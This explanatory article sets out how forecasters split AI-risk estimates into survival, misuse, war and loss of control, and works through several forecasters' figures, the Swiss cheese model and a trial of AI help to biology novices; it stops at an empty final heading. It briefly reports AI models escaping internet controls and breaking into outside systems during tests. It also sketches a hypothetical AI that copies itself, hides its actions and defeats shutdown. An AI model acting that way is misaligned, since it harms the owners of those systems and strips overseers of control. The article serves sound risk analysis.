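# The chance that AI leads to a good future: how forecasters separate misuse, loss of control and what follows survival

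## What these estimates try to measure

Forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are often given as a single probability, such as a 10% chance of disaster or an 80% chance that things turn out well. AI researchers, forecasters and commentators have offered such numbers for years, but they do not all mean the same thing by "disaster" or "well". Many of the more hopeful hold some version of the view that AI will probably go well if humanity survives the coming years, and that the danger in those years comes mostly from people rather than machines. This view combines a conditional forecast with a claim about causes, and someone can accept either one and reject the other.

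Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped establish the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI, meaning AI about as capable as skilled humans across most intellectual work), divides the future into three phases. He told the podcaster Liron Shapira, in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, that the phases are from now to AGI, from AGI to superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything), and whatever follows. He expects the worst risks in the second phase, when he thinks human leaders will try to use AI of roughly human ability against one another. He is optimistic about what happens once superintelligence exists. He expects the most dangerous phase to be short, with AGI arriving around 2029 and vastly superhuman systems one and a half to three years later.

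Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive, expects a longer transition period. According to Gizmodo's *The World Will Enter a 15-Year AI Dystopia in 2027*, he expects 12 to 15 bad years, blames them on human values and greed, and thinks AI could be put to much better use afterwards. He expects surveillance, lost jobs and concentrated power during those years, whereas Goertzel also fears for humanity's survival. "Transition period" here means the years from today's AI until superintelligence exists and society has settled around it, but writers differ on when it happens and what they fear in it.

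### Probabilities for an event with no track record

The probability that AI leads to a good future is subjective, meaning that it expresses how confident a person is. A weather forecaster can check a 70% chance of rain against hundreds of similar days, but nobody has a record of past AI transitions. A subjective probability can be read as a betting price. Someone who gives a horse a 20% chance regards 20p as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the horse wins. Two well-informed people can give different probabilities without either having made an arithmetical mistake.

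Shapira, in *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, defends such numbers by pointing to prediction markets, where people bet on events that have never happened before and some bet with skill. This is a fair defence of the general practice, but it is weaker for extinction, because those markets eventually pay out and so show who had the skill. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has spent decades measuring the accuracy of forecasts, asks forecasters to define the outcome, set a deadline and wait. Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that waiting is not much of a test when the outcome is everyone's death. A defined outcome and a deadline are still worth demanding, and many published estimates lack one or both.

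A conditional probability is the probability of one thing if another is true. Suppose a traveller with a tight connection and no later flight has an 80% chance of catching her second plane and, if she does, a 90% chance of reaching a friend's wedding on time. The second figure is written P(wedding | connection) = 0.9, where the bar means "given". Her overall chance of arriving on time is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. If her friend hears only the 90% figure, he can't tell how likely she is to make the connection. A forecaster who says only that she is 90% confident about life after the transition has likewise given no opinion on the transition itself.

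### Outcomes that get confused

Extinction is the death of every human being. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) uses "x-risk" to mean only the risk that AI causes extinction. Most specialists use the "x" to mean "existential", which is broader. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or permanent, severe damage to humanity's future, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Shapira also defines doom broadly, as humanity permanently losing more than 99% of the value its future could have had, whether or not anyone is still alive.

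In the panel forecasts discussed in later sections, a global catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of people within five years, or over 800 million people at today's population. A catastrophe on this scale is not necessarily existential. Humanity recovered from the Black Death, which may have killed a tenth of the world's people. An existential catastrophe could also happen without mass deaths, if humans permanently lost control of their future.

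P(doom) is an informal term for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some people who use the term mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

Survival means getting through the transition period without extinction, unrecoverable collapse or permanent loss of human control. A good outcome is a future that the forecaster considers broadly positive, which requires more than survival. For example, a permanent worldwide dictatorship run by humans would count as survival, but hardly anyone would call it good, and most would call it an existential catastrophe. Subtracting someone's p(doom) from 100% therefore does not give their chance of survival, and it is an even less reliable measure of their chance of a good outcome.

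### The basic identity

Every possible future either includes survival or does not, so the probability of a good one is a sum:

P(good) = P(survival) × P(good | survival) + P(no survival) × P(good | no survival)

Since a good outcome requires survival, P(good | no survival) is zero, and everything after the plus sign vanishes:

P(good) = P(survival) × P(good | survival)

The chance of a good future is, by definition, the chance of survival multiplied by P(good | survival). This does not assume that surviving and prospering are independent, because P(good | survival) already accounts for whatever we would learn about the world from surviving. Forecasters with opposite opinions can reach the same total. One who puts survival at 90% and a good future after it at 50% arrives at 45%, as does one who puts survival at 50% and a good future after it at 90%. The two would probably want to spend money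 on quite different things.

The identity fails for anyone who would call a future good even though humans had permanently lost control of it. Goertzel may hold this view. He doubts that people will succeed in constraining a superintelligence, but expects it to care for humans anyway if its makers build it well. To apply the identity to his views, one would have to redefine survival so that it no longer included human control.

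*The basic case for better futures* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell, gives a similar formula, in which the expected value of the future is approximately Surviving × Flourishing. Surviving is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and Flourishing is the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. Forethought, the research organisation that published the paper, illustrates the formula in its essay *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) with an 80% chance of survival and a future 10% as good as the best feasible one. The expected value is then 8% of the best feasible value.

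That 10% measures how much of the possible value people would get, whereas P(good | survival) is the chance, given survival, that the future meets the forecaster's standard for "good". According to the essay, a future could be wonderful by today's standards and still fall far short of what was possible. A reader who takes "good" to mean "much better than now" could therefore accept the 10% and still put P(good | survival) at 90%.

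### Three sources of danger

Misuse means people deliberately using AI to do harm, with the AI doing what they ask. For example, a member of a small violent group asks a model how to make a pathogen spread more easily, the model gives a competent answer, and the group releases the modified pathogen.

Geopolitical competition means rivalry between states over AI that raises the risk of war, coercion or hasty deployment. For example, a government might learn that a nuclear-armed rival is months away from a decisive military system and bomb the rival's data centres first. Power seizure means that a small group uses AI to take or entrench control of a state or the world. For example, a president whose soldiers would refuse to fire on a crowd could replace them with machines that would obey. The two risks are closely related, because a state that builds AI to use against its enemies can also use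 it against its own citizens.

Loss of control means AI systems acting outside human control with no clear way to regain it. For example, a company might use an AI to design its successor, and the successor might then copy itself to computers the company does not own, conceal what it is doing and defeat every attempt to shut it down. If it goes on to take power from humans, the loss of control is also a takeover. The usual explanation for such behavior is misalignment, meaning the AI pursues aims its developers or users did not intend.

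Real events do not always fit neatly into these categories. Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* describes how OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test in 2026 got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Anthropic, another AI company, disclosed in July that its Claude models had broken into real systems during tests with an accidental internet connection. It first attributed these incidents mainly to faulty operations. In September, after finding a fourth, it gave more weight to the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness. Artem Dinaburg, a security researcher whom Hall interviewed, regards the incidents so far as generally a security matter. Experts disagree about the causes of break-ins that investigators can examine, so forecasters are unlikely to agree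 on how to divide up the causes of a catastrophe that has not happened.

The same weapon can also fit more than one category. hadad (2026) notes in the LessWrong post *P(doom | no AGI) > 0* that people discuss engineered disease both as something a misaligned AGI might deploy and as something bad actors might make with an AGI's help. One source of danger can contribute to another. Goertzel thinks that an AGI a state builds to dominate other states is less likely to grow into a benevolent superintelligence than one with a kinder purpose. If such a system later turned on everyone, one forecaster could count the disaster under geopolitical competition and another under loss of control.

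### Date and cause

"Near-term" against "long-run" is a distinction of date. "Human-caused" against "AI-caused" is a distinction of cause. The hopeful position in its popular form runs them together, with bad people first and rogue machines later, and it is easy to come away thinking that "near-term risk" simply means misuse. All four combinations are possible:

| | Within a few years | Decades from now |
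|---|---|---|
| People cause the harm | A terrorist group makes a pathogen with a model's help | A ruler uses superintelligence to make a regime permanent |
| AI causes the harm | A system improves itself rapidly and escapes control | AI systems that people have long relied on stop serving them |

Shapira puts most of his probability in the lower left of this table. He separates misuse from rogue AI much as others do, but thinks rogue AI is the more likely route to doom, and he gives a 10% chance of runaway self-improvement within a year or two. Goertzel, though worried about political leaders, also told Shapira that AI below human level could kill everybody. Faulty code connected to a military's nuclear or biological weapons might be enough to cause this disaster early, without a malicious person or superintelligence.

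The post by hadad nearly reverses the popular order. It calls AGI by far the most pressing existential risk, and almost certainly the cause if humanity dies within five years. The human-caused danger it describes for a world without AGI would come later. Researchers would work out how to make "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules) in 10 to 20 years, and a terrorist or rogue state would release it about five years after that. But "due to AGI" covers both a misaligned AGI and people misusing one, so the date alone does not show which of the two was the cause.

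Phases of technology also differ from calendar dates. On Goertzel's timetable, the world after superintelligence could begin in the early 2030s, which most people would call the near term.

### Who makes the estimates, and the news of September 2026

The estimates come from commentators such as Shapira, AI researchers giving their own views, survey respondents, and superforecasters, who have a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Recently, AI systems have begun making estimates too. Harford describes a project involving Tetlock, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI-caused losses ranging from a thousand lives to a tenth of the world's population. An advantage of including the smaller losses is that people can observe whether they occur.

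Until recently few people outside the field had heard of p(doom). On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was leaving Anthropic and had earlier worked at OpenAI, accused the leading AI companies on X of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that Coxon's post drew over 110 million views and that Senator Bernie Sanders was convening a briefing for colleagues. Some people suspected marketing, because Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public. By October Harford was calling p(doom) "suddenly mainstream", and Gowers had thrown out a half-written essay on extinction risk because the subject had moved so fast.

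Hubinger named an outcome and a deadline, which is more than many forecasters do, but he did not say how much of his 10% came from misuse and how much from loss of control. Retellings soon blurred what he had specified. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted him correctly but then restated the deadline as 2030, which shortens a decade to about four years. She also defined p(doom) as the likelihood that AI escapes human control and kills everyone, which excludes misuse, while Axios called "doom" a catch-all for both misuse and loss of control.

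Benthall (2026) took the title *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* from a phrase by the AI researcher Samuel Marks, and asked which outcomes count as similarly bad. Permanent loss of human control and endless tyranny are obvious candidates. A forecaster who counts them may report a much higher number than one who counts only deaths, even if the two agree about what will happen.

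## How one probability is split into stages and causes

Forecasters who agree on what counts as a bad outcome can still disagree about how it would happen, and a single percentage doesn't show this. To show it, they can divide the future into periods, divide disasters by cause, or list the ways humanity might escape. The choice of method matters because people's estimates for the parts often don't multiply or add up to the estimate they would have given for the whole.

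### Stages in time

Take an invented forecaster who gives a 10% chance that misuse or war ends the transition early. If humanity avoids that, she puts the chance of a later loss of control at 20%. If it avoids both, she thinks the future has a 70% chance of being good. Her overall figure is:

P(good) = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504, or about 50%

The other half of her probability consists of 10 percentage points for the early disaster, 18 for loss of control, and about 22 for futures in which humanity survives but she would not call the result good.

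Loss of control accounts for 18 points, although she rated it at 20%, because only 90% of her possible futures last long enough to face it (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18). The gap widens as the early risk grows. If she put the early risk at 50%, loss of control would fall to 10 points, even though the AI systems in her forecast would be just as dangerous as before. The larger risk can even end up with the smaller total. With an early risk of 25% and a 30% risk of losing control afterwards, the totals are 25 and 22.5 points. She would then name misuse or war as the most likely cause of disaster, even though people who reached the later stage would face more danger there. So a forecaster who calls misuse the bigger risk may mean that it is more dangerous, or only that it comes first.

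Going back to her original numbers, halving each risk in turn gives:

| Change | P(good) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 50.4% | |
| Early misuse or war, from 10% to 5% | 53.2% | 2.8 |
| Later loss of control, from 20% to 10% | 56.7% | 6.3 |
| Poor future after survival, from 30% to 15% | 61.2% | 10.8 |

Halving the early risk adds only 2.8 points to the chance of a good future, because 1 of the 5 points saved goes to loss of control and 1.2 go to poor futures. The table also assumes that each risk can change without affecting the others, but a government that prevented misuse by putting all advanced AI under one secretive agency might well make a later dictatorship more likely.

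The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *My AI Opinions*, defines a "point of no return" after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass that point will want to. If they don't eliminate humanity, he gives a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails its potential. The implied chance of avoiding both dangers is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. The second danger accounts for 24 percentage points of the remaining 44%.

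The 30% covers partly misaligned AIs and AIs loyal to an abhorrent regime, but also a bioweapon or nuclear war on the way to superintelligence, which could happen before any AI reached the point of no return. His two steps are therefore not an earlier and a later stage, and his 24 points combine early and late events with both human and AI causes.

### Splitting by cause

In 2023 the AI researcher Paul Christiano published a set of probabilities that separated AI takeover from everything else that might go wrong. They are now dated, since AI has changed a great deal in three years, but few forecasters have broken down their estimates so fully. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI able to make human labour obsolete.

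| Outcome | Through takeover | Without takeover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 11% | 9% | 20% |
| Humanity's future is irreversibly damaged within ten years of powerful AI | 22% | 24% | 46% |

The rows overlap, so adding 20% to 46% would count many of the same disasters twice. Christiano's 22% for takeover consists of 15% for AI systems that humans build and 7% for even smarter systems that those AIs build. The 24 points without takeover consist of 9% for most humans dying in some other way, such as a more destructive war or terrorism, and 15% for other irreversible mistakes during a period of very fast change. His examples of these mistakes were people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia and making unwise commitments.

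From these figures one can work out how he rated the future if AI does not take over. The chance of no takeover is 78%, and the chance of no irreversible damage at all is 54%, so:

P(undamaged | no takeover) = 54 / 78 = 69%

This treats the whole 22% as falling within the ten years, which Christiano said was almost true. It also leaves out anything irreversible that happens after that.

The 69% differs from his P(good | survival) because the 78% used to calculate it still includes the 9% of cases in which most people die, which Christiano said he had treated as roughly the same as extinction. Removing those cases leaves 69 points, and 54 / 69 is 78%. This assumes that humanity survives, in the minimal sense, all the dystopias and blunders in his 15%. A future can also escape irreversible damage without being good, so the recalculated 78% is closer to an upper limit on his P(good | survival)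 than to an estimate of it.

Christiano's figures don't show that people are a greater danger than AI takeover, even though slightly more than half of the 46% involves no takeover. War, terrorism and similar causes make up only 9 of the 46 points. Much of the other 15 points involves no intent to harm. A society that drives itself crazy with new technology, for example, has not suffered misuse in the usual sense. The figures also don't show that human dangers would come first, because both kinds are counted over the same ten years.

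Christiano also told readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure. He said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, so any figures derived from his percentages are at least as rough.

All these figures assume that people try to prevent takeover. Christiano thought that if nobody made any effort, the chance of human-built AI taking over would be about 50% rather than 15%, and that if the neglect went on indefinitely, the eventual chance might be 80–90%. He doubted that "no effort" was fully coherent, since the estimate depends heavily on what it means and voluntary measures are hard to distinguish from government regulation. A reader who gave a figure above 95% was assuming a different and much worse situation, in which whatever people tried turned out to be insufficient.

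Alexander similarly puts the chance that the first AIs past the point of no return want to eliminate humanity at 50% if companies pursue safety only as far as normal commercial incentives push them, and at 20% given what they do now. For both men, more than half of the danger depends on how hard people try, so their lower figures would be a poor reason to try less.

### Routes to survival

Forecasters can also ask what would have to go right for humanity to survive. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four safeguards using the "Swiss cheese" model from accident prevention, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up. In a technical plateau, the science proves too hard and AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. If neither plateau happens,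 humanity may still survive through alignment, because the AI systems' goals keep them from destroying humanity, or through oversight, because people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

The three philosophers see a difficulty with each. Money and talent are flowing into AI, which makes a technical plateau doubtful. A ban needs worldwide agreement, but every country wants the benefits of AI. AI systems may compete with humans for resources and resist human plans to control them. Oversight has to become more reliable as the systems become more powerful, but people can make it only so reliable.

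Humanity is destroyed only if every layer fails, so the probability is a product of four failures, each conditional on the ones before. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate it with imaginary forecasters. The middle columns below give the chance that each layer works if the earlier ones have failed:

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
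| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their estimates differ only ninefold on each layer. These estimates don't narrow down the probability, but they show which layers two people would have to argue about. The alignment fan and the cultural plateau fan, for instance, disagree most about alignment and oversight.

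Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the chance of destruction is significant, "say at least 5%". If the two plateaus together have an 80% chance of saving humanity, they argue, alignment and oversight must together succeed at least 75% of the time to keep the total risk below 5%. They regard this as a strong commitment, but giving each of these two layers an even chance is enough to reach 75%. The argument is stronger against people who expect AI to keep advancing. If the plateaus have only a 20% chance, alignment and oversight must succeed about 94% of the time, which is hard to defend for problems that nobody has yet solved.

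They also define "survival" unusually, as humanity avoiding extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices for a few thousand years. A future in which AI systems hold political power over humans who remain fairly free in their private lives could still count as survival. Christiano would count that as a takeover, so his 22% and their 5% measure different outcomes.

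The four layers also do little to separate risks by cause. The technical plateau protects against both terrorists and rogue AI, because in that scenario no AI system becomes powerful enough for either threat. Alignment and oversight mainly concern the goals of AI systems. An AI that helps its owner start a plague is aligned in the sense that it does what its owner wants, but the result is disastrous. Cappelen and colleagues think the classification of such cases makes little difference to the total probability, but it matters a lot when judging whether people or machines are the bigger worry.

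### One forecaster's estimate, a year apart

Shapira lists eleven claims, which he calls the Doom Train, and argues that anyone who rejects AI doom must accept at least one of them. Liam Robins (2026) assigns probabilities to these claims and combines them in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*. When he did the same in June 2025, he got 3.38%.

His estimate includes two routes to disaster. In August 2026 he put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 95%. For an AI to be dangerously misaligned, intelligence must not make it morally good (85%), it must want to expand without limit (75%), and researchers must fail to align it (80%), which gives a combined chance of 51%. The AI must then go far beyond human intelligence, pose a physical threat and choose not to spare humanity, each of which he considers 99% likely, and humans must fail to stop it in time (70%). This route contributes 33 percentage points.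 On the other route, the AI itself is safe, but he gives a 20% chance that peace does not follow. That adds 9 points, for a total of 42.2%.

Only three inputs had moved since 2025. The last column shows what each change would have done to the old total, which was about 37.6%, if the others had stayed the same:

| Claim | June 2025 | August 2026 | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is not coming soon | 15% | 5% | +4.4 |
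| Intelligence yields moral goodness | 30% | 15% | +4.4 |
| Humans would stop a misaligned AGI in time | 20% | 30% | −3.5 |

Robins expected AGI sooner because of better AI agents and AI-driven breakthroughs in mathematics. He became somewhat less confident that intelligent systems are good after models took actions that they themselves described as wrong, such as hacking into other organisations' databases. The recent incidents also made him more hopeful in one respect, because they suggested that dangers will appear gradually, with warnings that people notice.

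Most of the jump from 3.38% to 17.42% comes from how Robins adjusted the result, and very little comes from the inputs. In 2025 he thought his total was far too high and cut it by a factor of eleven, because past predictions of doom had failed, superforecasters were unworried, and AI developers and officials seemed calm. He called these adjustments Bayes factors. A Bayes factor measures how strongly evidence favours one hypothesis over another, and it should be multiplied by the odds, but Robins multiplied it by the probability. Applying the same factors to the odds would have given about 5.1%.

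By 2026 he had dropped two of the three reasons. He now takes a weighted average, with 60% of the weight on the superforecasters' median of 0.88% for 2050 and 40% on his own 42.22%:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

If Robins had kept the old method and changed only the three inputs, his estimate would have risen from 3.4% to 3.8%. With the old inputs and the new method, it would have been about 15.6%. He admits that the 60% is largely arbitrary, and that he could have adjusted his figure logarithmically rather than linearly. Averaging the logarithms of the odds with the same weights gives 4.9%. The average also combines forecasts of two different things, because the superforecasters were asked about an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity. During one podcast with Shapira, Robins's estimate rose from 3% to 8%. The two decimal places in 17.42% come from the arithmetic and don't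 indicate how accurate the estimate is.

The Doom Train also covers some dangers better than others. Most of its claims are about rogue AI, and only one, near the end, is about human conflict. The calculation counts the world as safe if AGI does not come soon, so it leaves out a plague made with the help of a weaker system. Someone who thought such misuse was the main danger could fill in every box honestly and still get a total that excluded it.

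### When multiplication misleads

Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, but the right ones are hard to estimate because each has to account for everything forecasters would learn about the world if the earlier steps had happened.

Suppose each of the four layers in the Swiss cheese model fails half the time. If the failures are unrelated, all four fail 6.25% of the time. Now suppose instead that the world is equally likely to be careful or reckless. In a careful world each layer fails 20% of the time, and in a reckless one 80%. Each layer, taken alone, still fails half the time, but the chance that all four fail is now:

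0.5 × 0.2⁴ + 0.5 × 0.8⁴ = 20.6%

The risk has more than tripled. After one failure, a reckless world looks more likely, so the second layer's chance of failing should rise to 68%, and the chances for later layers should rise further. A forecaster who gives each of the four layers a 50% chance of failing has not updated her later estimates to reflect the earlier failures they assume. This dependence is plausible because the competitive pressure that prevents a ban might also lead companies to rush their alignment work.

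In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates calculated a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, but he considered averages misleading when the probability of each step is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. He preferred to say that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. In the example above, the risk is under 0.2% in the careful world and 41% in the reckless one. Knowing that the risk differs this much between worlds is useful, but someone who can't tell which world she is in should still use the average when deciding how much to spend on protection.

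The best-known criticism of staged estimates is ten years old. It is *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. His example was an estimate by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. After Trump had cleared four of them, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of clearing the other two, while prediction markets put the chance at 74%. Yudkowsky saw three errors in estimates of this type. People don't update their estimates for later stages enough when they imagine the earlier ones succeeding. They treat a stage as necessary when the outcome could happen without it. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so with enough stages they can make any outcome look unlikely.

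Trump's success alone does not prove Silver wrong, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. The gap between 25% and 74% is better evidence, though by then bettors in the markets had more to go on than his clearing four hurdles. Readers of Yudkowsky's post also objected to the word "fallacy". One reader who had taken part in the Good Judgement Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time.

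The dispute has since moved to AI. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimated a 2.6% chance of extinction or disempowerment from misaligned AI. He multiplied a 90% chance that someone builds superintelligent agents, a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to align them, a 30% chance that better methods also fail, a 40% chance that humanity doesn't shut the systems down after a near miss, and an 80% chance that they can then defeat humanity. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accused him of all three errors Yudkowsky had described. Bentham's Bulldog had already answered the general charge, writing that he conditioned each step on the earlier ones and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply at all.

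Both have a point. The blogger's steps are correctly phrased as conditional probabilities. But if his estimate for each of the five is ten percentage points too low, the answer should be 7.2% rather than 2.6%. He separately gives misuse 8%, three times his figure for misalignment, which matches the popular view that people are the greater danger. If he reached the 8% in a single judgment, part of that difference could come from the method, because people tend to give a cause a lower probability when they break it into five uncertain steps than when they estimate it as a whole.

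Multiplication can exaggerate danger just as easily. Harms gives the example of someone who thinks humanity must survive superintelligence every year for a century, and to whom a 99% chance of survival seems reasonable for each year. The result is a 63% chance of doom, although no single guess looks alarming. Multiplying makes the outcome that requires the most steps look unlikely. In the Swiss cheese model, that outcome is disaster, because every safeguard has to fail. A good future looks unlikely instead when a forecast lists many conditions for it, since ten conditions at 90% each leave only a 35% chance.

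### Disasters with more than one cause

When the risk is split by cause, the parts add up to the total only if no disaster belongs to two categories. Suppose misuse contributes to a disaster in 10% of all possible futures and loss of control does in 15%, including 5% in which both do. Adding 10% and 15% gives 25%, but this counts the shared 5% twice, so the total risk is 20%.

One remedy is to define the categories so that they can't overlap. *We made a map of the doom debate*, by Herrington, describes an online tree of questions that a group at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, built in 2026. Each question has two possible answers. The questions include whether AI makes the catastrophe more likely and whether most of the danger comes from one AI or several. If it comes from one, further questions cover whether that AI has an internal model of the harm it is causing and whether it expects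 that harm. Users enter their own probabilities, and the site works out which disagreement with another person matters most. Building the tree led the group to take more seriously a case they had barely considered, in which a powerful and otherwise aligned AI makes a mistake. That case is neither misuse nor a machine revolt, so a forecast divided into those two categories can easily miss it.

The tree's tidy branches leave out questions that some readers wanted answered, such as whether governments would agree to a ban or how hard alignment is. These readers thought the question of what the AI expects was irrelevant to the size of the risk. The group itself argued over what it means for AI to "drive" a catastrophe.

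Defining the causes carefully helps little if a bad outcome needs several of them together. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak (2026) lists catastrophic misuse, loss of control, concentration of power and a geopolitical shift towards authoritarian states, then adds a category he calls "hot mess". Barak, a computer scientist with posts at Harvard and OpenAI, thinks AI will more likely than not turn out very well. If it doesn't, he guesses that no single event or cause will be to blame. He compares this to the First World War, which became a four-year global conflict that none of the parties had intended.

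In his scenario, people blame AI for job losses, and the backlash slows data centre construction. Computing power becomes scarce and goes to the richest customers. A terrorist group then uses AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack, and the US government panics and withdraws new models from general use. Secret development continues, and the public learns of it when misaligned models act in the outside world without permission. China starts its own secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

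A forecaster could classify this war as geopolitical competition, because of how it ends, or as misuse, because of the attack that led to the secrecy. Misaligned models also contributed. If the war required all three causes, preventing any one of them would have prevented all the deaths, so a forecaster could attribute the whole disaster to each. Making the shares of blame add up to 100% would be an accounting choice.

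Barak gives no probability for the hot mess, and he defines it so broadly, as a mixture of "none of the above" and "all of the above", that it was likely to rank above narrower categories. He also asks about outcomes that are very bad for the United States or the world, which need not be existential. The table could still add up with a separate row for his category, but a large number in that row would not help anyone decide whether to spend money on vaccines, arms control or alignment. Barak responds by favouring work that would help in most of his scenarios, such as technical safety research and better defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases.

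## Misuse by individuals and groups: why many expect it first

The argument for expecting misuse before takeover is that fewer things have to go wrong for it to happen. Misuse requires an AI that can help with something terrible and one person who wants to do it. Some people already have terrible intentions, so on this argument misuse becomes a danger as soon as the tools are good enough. Takeover requires an AI with aims of its own, the ability to act on them, and the failure of the safeguards meant to stop it.

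An AI that could overpower humanity could also help someone commit an atrocity, but an AI could help with an atrocity long before it could overpower anyone. So the ability needed for misuse can't arrive later than the ability needed for takeover. This is a better reason to expect misuse first than the claim that misuse requires two conditions and takeover three, because that count depends on how finely one divides the conditions. An attacker also needs materials, practical skill and the luck to avoid detection, and usually has to get past safeguards.

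This makes misuse possible first, but it happens first only if somebody tries. Boaz Barak, in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, puts ChatGPT's users at nearly a billion. Nobody knows what share of them would attempt mass murder given the means, but even one in a hundred million would be about ten people.

The argument that misuse will come first also often makes an unfair comparison, between misuse of any size and only the largest losses of control. Small losses of control have already happened, including the break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models in 2026. A fairer comparison is between catastrophic misuse and catastrophic loss of control. It is less obvious which of those would come first, because killing a large part of humanity probably takes much more help from an AI than a local attack does.

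There is little evidence about intent. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* reported in September 2026 that the company had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". This does not establish that they intended to make weapons, because the same research may serve medicine. Anthropic wrote in August that sophisticated actors exploit this ambiguity to make dangerous work look ordinary. The people it blocked were scientists, whereas the popular argument is usually about amateurs.

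Barak points out that cyberattacks are common but biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear attacks are very rare. He attributes this to physical obstacles, such as getting materials and avoiding detection. Better AI could make these attacks much more common if they are rare because few people are able to carry them out, but it will change less if they are rare because few people want to.

### The trial with 153 novices

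By early 2025, AI systems were outscoring biologists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. But someone can get excellent written advice and still ruin an experiment. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, help beginners in a real laboratory.

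The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked independently and without human guidance. The models' safety filters were switched off, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

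Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The closest to significance was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded. The AI group also did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the chance of success, to 2.62.

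So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but the models may still have given useful help.

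The trial's conditions may also have made AI look more or less helpful than it would be in a real attack. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as a real attacker would. But many of them were not skilled at using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial who wrote the METR post, says nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the help AI gives in practice. He also stresses that this trial tested only novices. Trials of expert teams would be harder to run, partly because experts are harder to recruit and novel research is harder to score.

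The results surprised most people who had tried to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how many novices would complete the core tasks. The median forecasts were:

| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
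| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but did worst. The samples were small, so this isn't strong evidence that superforecasters judge biological risk better, but it is a reason not to treat an expert's alarm as a measure of the actual risk.

### Evidence since the trial

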